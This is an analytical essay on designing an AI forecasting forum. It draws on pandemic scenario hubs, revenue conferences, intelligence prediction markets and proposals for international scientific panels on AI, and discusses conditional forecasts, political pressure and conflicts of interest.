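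American modellers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 to make longer-term projections. In a typical round, organisers picked two major uncertainties, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread. They combined a high and a low value of each to make four scenarios. Each team projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the coming months under all four. The organisers then averaged the teams' probabilities in each scenario, so the published range was wider when the models disagreed.

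Scoring these projections was difficult because reality never matched a scenario exactly. If a team projected 50,000 hospital admissions on the assumption that 80% of adults would get vaccinated, and only 70% did, a count of 60,000 would not prove the model wrong. The error has two parts:

$$y - m(s) = \bigl[y - m(x)\bigr] + \bigl[m(x) - m(s)\bigr]$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *m*(*s*) is the model's projection under the scenario, and *m*(*x*) is what it would have projected under the conditions that actually occurred. The first bracket is the error due to the model, and the second is the error due to the scenario. Huntington separated the errors in the oil forecasts in much the same way.

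Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the hub in 2023. They compared each scenario's assumptions about vaccination and variants with what later happened, so they could judge the models mainly on the weeks when a scenario was still close to reality. Scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made their assumptions wrong. During those weeks, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single model, and outcomes fell within its stated ranges about as often as they should. Even a good model could give very poor projections after the assumptions failed.

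A forum on AI could use the same approach. Suppose a model projects a 50% time horizon of 120 hours by the end of 2027 if the computing power used for training triples every year, but it only doubles each year and the horizon turns out to be 50 hours. If rerunning the model with the actual growth rate gives 80 hours, then 40 hours of the 70-hour miss came from the scenario and 30 came from the model. This works only if the forum has kept the original code and AI companies reveal how much computing power they used.

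### What would carry over to AI

| Forum | Purpose | Procedure | Measured result | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East African climate forum, to 2015 | Warn users about the coming season | National forecasters negotiate probabilities | Little skill in one season and some in the other, with heavy hedging | Good for questions that repeat every few months |
| State revenue conferences | Set a figure for the budget | Officials agree on one number | About as accurate as other methods, but Florida's legislature accepts the result | Good for a planning assumption, poor for showing disagreement |
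| Energy Modeling Forum | Explain why long-range models differ | Modellers and users run common scenarios | No score for insights, and large errors in oil-price forecasts of the 1980s | Good for finding cruxes |
| British and American pandemic groups | Guide policy for the next weeks or months | Teams model separately and organisers combine the results | Combined projections mostly beat single models | Good for near-term and conditional forecasts |

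An AI forum could borrow from all the forums in the table, though none is a good model on its own. Its members could run common scenarios to find out why they disagree, as the energy modellers did, and score short-range forecasts, as the pandemic groups did. If ministers need a planning figure, officials could agree on one in a separate process like Florida's. Keeping that process separate matters because a group that has to agree on one number would have an incentive to hide the disagreements the forum is meant to show.

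Florida's rule about current law would be particularly useful for AI, because forecasters often make different assumptions about whether governments or companies will slow development, and some don't state theirs. The chair could ask everyone for a baseline forecast that assumes no new laws or pauses, and then for separate forecasts of what each proposed policy would change. Education and defence officials could also start from the same baseline, as Florida's forecasters of school enrolment and tax revenue do.

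AI changes faster than most of what these forums forecast. The African forecasters can use decades of rainfall records to estimate how often a season is wet or dry. Revenue forecasters get new figures every month for taxes that have existed for generations. AI has no normal year to use as a baseline, and its benchmarks often saturate within two years. The closest comparison is with the pandemic hub, whose scenarios lasted about five months before a new variant made them obsolete. A new training method could do the same to AI scenarios. The organisers should give each scenario an expiry date, list the events that would end it sooner, and tell ministers promptly if one happens.

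Revenue forecasts lose accuracy with each week between preparation and use, and AI forecasts probably lose it faster because AI capabilities change so quickly. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by almost 70% during a three-month drafting process. A forum could use the earlier weeks to discuss definitions and evidence, then collect forecasts in the last week before publication.

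Averaging forecasts is likely to help less for AI than it did in the pandemic. Epidemiologists had built many models before COVID-19 and could adapt them, although the models often used the same case counts. AI has fewer detailed forecasting models, and several draw on METR's time horizons. If five teams extend the same series, their average will mostly repeat that series and its errors. A forum would learn more from a team that used something else, such as company revenue, electricity use or the share of freelance work that AI can complete, even if its model was less sophisticated. Krause and Douglas's result is a reason to keep the group that writes the final statement small, but many more people can submit forecasts without coordinating.

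The biggest difference between AI and these fields is access to data. Florida's forecasters can see the state's tax receipts, national weather services share measurements, and governments gave modellers data on hospital admissions during the pandemic. In AI, some of the best evidence belongs to competing companies that may gain or lose money from a forum's conclusions. A company that showed its data only to friendly forecasters could make them look more skilled than they are.

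Krause and Douglas's advice to rely only on common information from independent staff would prevent this, but a forum that followed it strictly might have to ignore the most important evidence. As a compromise, staff with no financial interest in the companies could examine the data in confidence and give every member the same summary. METR's researchers did something similar at Anthropic, but the company redacted the evidence that mattered most. If a summary leaves out important evidence, the staff should say what kind it is, and members should forecast both before and after seeing the summary. Readers could then tell how much of the forum's conclusion depends on data they can't check.

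The forums also differ in how easily they can correct their forecasting habits. East Africa's forecasters leaned towards "near normal" for years, and researchers could measure this because the forum published probabilities every season and rain gauges and satellites recorded the rainfall. AI forecasters may hedge similarly by choosing a date between the two camps, which is unlikely to look foolish to either. Nobody will know for years whether their AGI forecasts were hedged in this way. But if the same people also forecast next quarter's benchmark scores, the forum can check whether the results are repeatedly further from the middle than its members expected.

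## What happens when decision-makers take part?

Florida's revenue forecasters know that the legislature needs their figure to write a budget. AI forecasters often have no particular decision in mind. They answer questions that interest them or that someone can score later, and officials then have to work out whether the answers affect their options. Officials who take part in a forum can help by explaining what they have to decide and when. They can also make the forecasts worse by pressuring the experts or inviting only those who agree with them.

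### What officials can add

An official can tell the forum what choice she faces, when she has to make it, what probability would change her choice, and which policies she is considering. *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, from the UK government, already requires British intelligence analysts to understand which decisions their customer has to make and why she needs the assessment.

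Different policies need different forecasts. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that security measures should respond as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if the model isn't on sale yet. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI can wait until the effects on employment are visible, but governments need years to set up the schemes that deliver it. A labour ministry therefore needs forecasts mainly to decide when to start setting up those schemes.

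Officials may find the probability threshold hardest to supply. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, yet RAND's researchers observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They are wary of automatic responses because people dispute what a milestone means once it is reached. An official could make a smaller commitment, such as reopening a decision within a month if the forum's forecast rises above 25%.

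### A rule that takes 18 months

Suppose that at the end of November 2026 a ministry is considering a rule that would make AI companies protect their models from foreign spies. Officials want it in force before any company has a model that can do nearly all AI research. They need 18 months to consult, write the rule and train inspectors. If they miss the current session of parliament, they will have to wait a year to start, so the rule would come into force at the end of either May 2028 or May 2029.

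If the model arrives after May 2029, the rule will be in time either way. If it arrives by May 2028, the rule will be late either way, but starting now gives 12 more months of protection. If it arrives in the year between, starting now gives about six more months on average. For a forecaster who gives the first period a probability of *p₁* and the year between a probability of *p₂*, the expected gain from starting now, in months of protection, is

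$$G = 12\,p_1 + 6\,p_2$$

The ministry has to decide what that protection is worth. Suppose it expects theft to cost £50 million for each month such a model is unprotected, and starting a year early to cost £60 million. Starting now is worthwhile if *G* is above 1.2 months.

| Forecaster | Median date | Chance by May 2028 | Chance in the next 12 months | Gain from starting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
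| Gita | 2028 | 50% | 20% | 7.2 months | Start now |
| Hugo | 2031 | 10% | 10% | 1.8 months | Start now |
| Iris | 2045 | 10% | 5% | 1.5 months | Start now |
| Jon | 2045 | 2% | 3% | 0.4 months | Wait |
| Kim | 2060 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 months | Wait |

Gita's and Iris's forecasts both support starting now, although their medians are 17 years apart. Jon has the same median as Iris, but his forecast supports a different choice. The chair should ask Iris and Jon why they disagree about the next two and a half years, rather than spend time on whether Jon or Kim is right about the 2040s and 2050s.

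Whether the model arrives in early 2027 or early 2028 also makes no difference to this choice, since starting now gains 12 months in both cases. The arrival date would matter if the ministry could issue an emergency order within three months. Officials should therefore list all their options before the forecasters start work, because each new option can change which disagreements matter.

The ministry's own figures can matter more than any forecast. Even Gita's forecast would not justify starting now if theft cost only £5 million a month, and even Kim's would justify it if the figure were £300 million. In either case the forum could skip the argument about dates. The £60 million is also easy to underestimate. RAND's researchers point out that early rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and that nobody can count the research the rules prevented.

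### Forecasts under each policy

The ministry also needs to know whether the rule would work. RAND's researchers think officials underuse forecasts partly because, when told that an event has a 20% chance, they can't tell whether their own actions would change that. The researchers recommend asking for forecasts under different policies. The forum could estimate the chance of theft with the rule, with a voluntary code and with neither.

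Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, tried something similar in 2023. Metaculus says the workshop lasted two days and had about 20 participants. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI improved and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts then named developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. For the top twenty or so developments, the organisers and experts listed possible government policies and agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster answered the questions.

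One pair of forecasts concerned policies on computer hardware. The median chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one forecast, presumably with the policies, and 68% in the other, presumably without them. An official could at least see how large an effect the participants expected. But only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. The official would also need to know whether having fewer organisations at the forefront would make AI safer.

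Some of the workshop's assumptions no longer hold. In one team's scenario of a long pause in AI development, China still lacked a model as good as GPT-4 when the pause began. Chinese companies have since easily passed that level. When an assumption like this fails, the forum should redo any policy forecast that depends on it.

Conditional forecasts can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40% chance of theft, or fairly safe, with a 4% chance. The rule would halve the risk in both. But the government would adopt it 90% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% of the time in the safe one. A forecaster who hears that the government has adopted the rule will reasonably conclude that the world is probably dangerous:

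| Question | Chance of theft with the rule | Chance of theft without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the government adopts the rule, or doesn't? | 18% | 8% |
| What happens if a coin toss decides whether it adopts the rule? | 11% | 22% |

Both rows are correct, but an official who wants to know what the rule would achieve needs the second row. The organisers should tell forecasters to assume that the government's choice reveals nothing about the danger.

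### Do officials use forecasts?

RAND's summary gives no source for its claim that decision-makers underuse forecasts, but American intelligence agencies are a well-documented example. From 2010 to 2020, they ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market in its whole run.

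The market had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on, then returned it to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the money ran out in 2020. IARPA's tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won, had even less influence on finished reports. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from such polls in a report, though the agencies did circulate the project's training material.

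Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, including analysts, military planners and ambassadors. They described obstacles to using forecasting platforms, including bureaucratic politics (60% of interviewees), a lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Bureaucratic politics includes the fear that the platforms devalue expertise, or that managers will use a few wrong forecasts against an analyst. Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and only 8% that the reasoning behind the numbers was hard to see.

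These percentages are rough. The researchers asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, sorted the answers into five barriers chosen in advance, and counted an answer towards a barrier if even one researcher thought it fitted. Most of the interviewees also had some connection with forecasting projects. Still, the market's history suggests that good forecasts are not enough, and that a forum on AI needs a government office with the money and the duty to use the forum's results.

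In April 2020 the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) reports that 1,300 people from 41 departments and other bodies made more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year, on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. By February 2023 the tournament had about 2,000 forecasters and was comparing results on identical science and technology questions with INFER, an American government-backed programme (INFER, 2023). Officials who make forecasts probably become better at reading them, but these figures measure participation and are not evidence that any minister changed a decision.

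Experts and officials often avoid giving numerical probabilities. At a June 2026 panel, Tetlock said that famous forecasters have little reason to give them, because they can tie at best and can lose status by being wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* says that British intelligence analysts use set phrases with published probability ranges because a figure like 55% could look too precise.

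On the same panel, Ezra Karger said that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said she judges disaster planning by how much harm it avoids, such as whether 4,000 people die or 100,000. She wants predictions to inform a decision, but thinks a person should make it using their own judgement and take responsibility for it. For an official like her, a forecast of what each option would achieve is more useful than a predicted date for AGI.

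Critics of forecasting research doubt that it has much influence. In an online debate, some objected that saying forecasts "informed" a policy doesn't show that they changed it, let alone improved it. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who has an interest in defending it as a co-founder, agreed with much of this. He said the institute had influenced AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and had advised senior American security officials, but that he couldn't give details because of confidentiality. Instead, the institute shows its funders the evidence so that they can judge its influence themselves.

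He gave one example that outsiders can partly check. The 2022 persuasion tournament helped inspire Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to request proposals for better AI benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the tournament. But Coefficient Giving is a foundation that has funded the institute's research, so the example is weak evidence about governments. The confidential cases may be real and important, but nobody else can assess them. He also conceded that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped, and that researchers still struggle to fit policy forecasts to what decision-makers need. A public forum could do better by asking officials to record their intended decision before and after they see the forecasts, and publishing both records once secrecy no longer matters.

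### Pressure, selection and conflicts of interest

Officials who help write a forecast may try to soften it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, warn that political interests are especially likely to dilute findings when scientists assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the IPCC's scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. A veto would protect forecasts less well than established findings, because an official who asks for 20% instead of 30% is not contradicting an established finding.

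To prevent this, officials could choose the questions and leave the answers to the forecasters, who would submit them privately. Staff would publish the answers before any official could comment on them. But governments may care less about a text they did not help to write. Pouget and colleagues say that involving policymakers in drafting is a powerful way to get them to accept the findings.

A minister can also get the answer she wants by choosing the panel's members. In the earlier example, one camp gave an event a 60% chance and the other gave it 2%, and a programme was worth funding if the probability was above 25%. A panel of ten with seven members from the first camp has a mean forecast of 43%. With only three, the mean is 19%, so the minister could reject the programme without asking anyone to change their forecast.

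An independent body could instead choose the members from open nominations, using published criteria. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that the UN Secretary-General nominate experts and a council of 40 countries approve them. Choosing members this way takes time, and a minister may get a panel she doesn't trust. Even a fair procedure can't establish how many seats each camp should get, which is another reason to report each camp's forecasts separately.

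AI companies have a financial stake in a forum's conclusions, and they can influence the measurements that forecasters rely on. RAND's researchers report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

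Under Morse and colleagues' proposal, nobody who currently works for a company or government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, could sit on the UN panel's main committee. Companies would advise it through a separate council, and up to three experts with industry ties could join each working group of 15 to 20. The committee would lose people who know how well unreleased models perform, but former employees could still join even if they owned valuable shares. A forecasting forum could let company staff submit forecasts, publish those forecasts separately, and exclude the staff from the group that writes the final statement. Companies might then share less data because they would have less influence.

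### Forecasts that change the outcome

RAND's researchers warn that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Policymakers can also respond to a forecast, which can make it impossible to publish a single correct one. Suppose a theft has a 60% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it adopts a rule, and the government will adopt the rule only if the published forecast is above 50%. If the forum publishes a number above 50%, the government adopts the rule and the true chance is 20%. If it publishes 50% or less, the government does nothing and the true chance is 60%, so no number the forum publishes can be correct.

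Publishing both figures with their conditions solves the problem and stops people from blaming forecasters for a warning that worked. But it gives forecasters much more work. With three policies and two levels of investment, each question has six versions, so a forecaster with 36 questions has to give 216 answers. At most a sixth of them can ever be scored, because only one combination of conditions can happen.

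Investors may also act on forecasts before the public sees them. The forum could release its results to everyone at an announced time, as statistical offices do with economic data, but ministers would then have no time to prepare a response beforehand.

### Who should host the forum?

Three proposals for scientific bodies on AI would give governments very different amounts of power. None was a plan for a forecasting forum, so the last column gives an assessment of how each would suit one.

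| Proposal | Who writes the findings | What governments can do | Main difficulty for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues, political track | Scientists and governments, through the UN | Help to write the report | It could take several years |
| Pouget and colleagues, scientific track | Independent academics, at least once a year | Endorse the questions | Governments may ignore it |
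| Morse and colleagues | An expert committee, once a year | Approve the experts, amend the text by a two-thirds vote, add dissenting footnotes | Governments could vote to change a probability |
| Bommasani | AI researchers, through the NeurIPS conference | No formal role proposed | Industry funding, and no place for officials |

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to every government. They wanted to keep the scientific track independent partly so that it could make forecasts, which governments might otherwise politicise. The UN later divided the work differently, between its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

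Morse and colleagues, also at Oxford, wanted to balance rigour with legitimacy in one body. Under their rules, 27 of 40 governments could change a sentence against the experts' wishes, and any single government could add a footnote recording its disagreement. The footnotes would suit a forecasting forum well, because they leave the experts' number in place and show who objects to it. The forum should not let governments amend the forecast itself, because a vote by 27 of them to lower it from 30% to 20% would not be evidence that 20% is correct.

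Bommasani makes the case for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He suggests a permanent working group, a special paper track, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks it can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. He also expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's job or that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. His main examples of questions to address are which tests of AI systems to trust and which systems a law should cover. NeurIPS would therefore be better suited to helping a forum choose its benchmarks than to advising ministers on when AGI will arrive.

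He also warns that several bodies working in parallel could fragment a consensus. That is less of a problem for forecasts. If two panels working separately reach similar numbers, a minister has more reason to trust those numbers, and if the panels disagree, she learns that the forecast depends on which panel she asks.

The separate tracks of Pouget and colleagues suit forecasting best, though the independent track still needs a host. They considered three:

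- **A network of national AI safety institutes** would have technical experts and close links to companies, but it depends on governments and covers few countries.
- **The OECD** has long experience of yearly technical reports, but it works by consensus among 38 governments, and China could not easily join as an equal.
- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, is more independent and more global, but it often has to raise money project by project.

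A forum for one country can focus less on global membership and more on working with its own ministers. A university or national science academy could run it with funding guaranteed for several years, so that no minister could close it after an unwelcome forecast. Officials would meet the forecasters separately to set the questions and discuss the results. Those meetings should be scheduled around real decisions rather than held annually. In the example of the security rule, a report published a month after the parliamentary deadline would delay the rule by a year.
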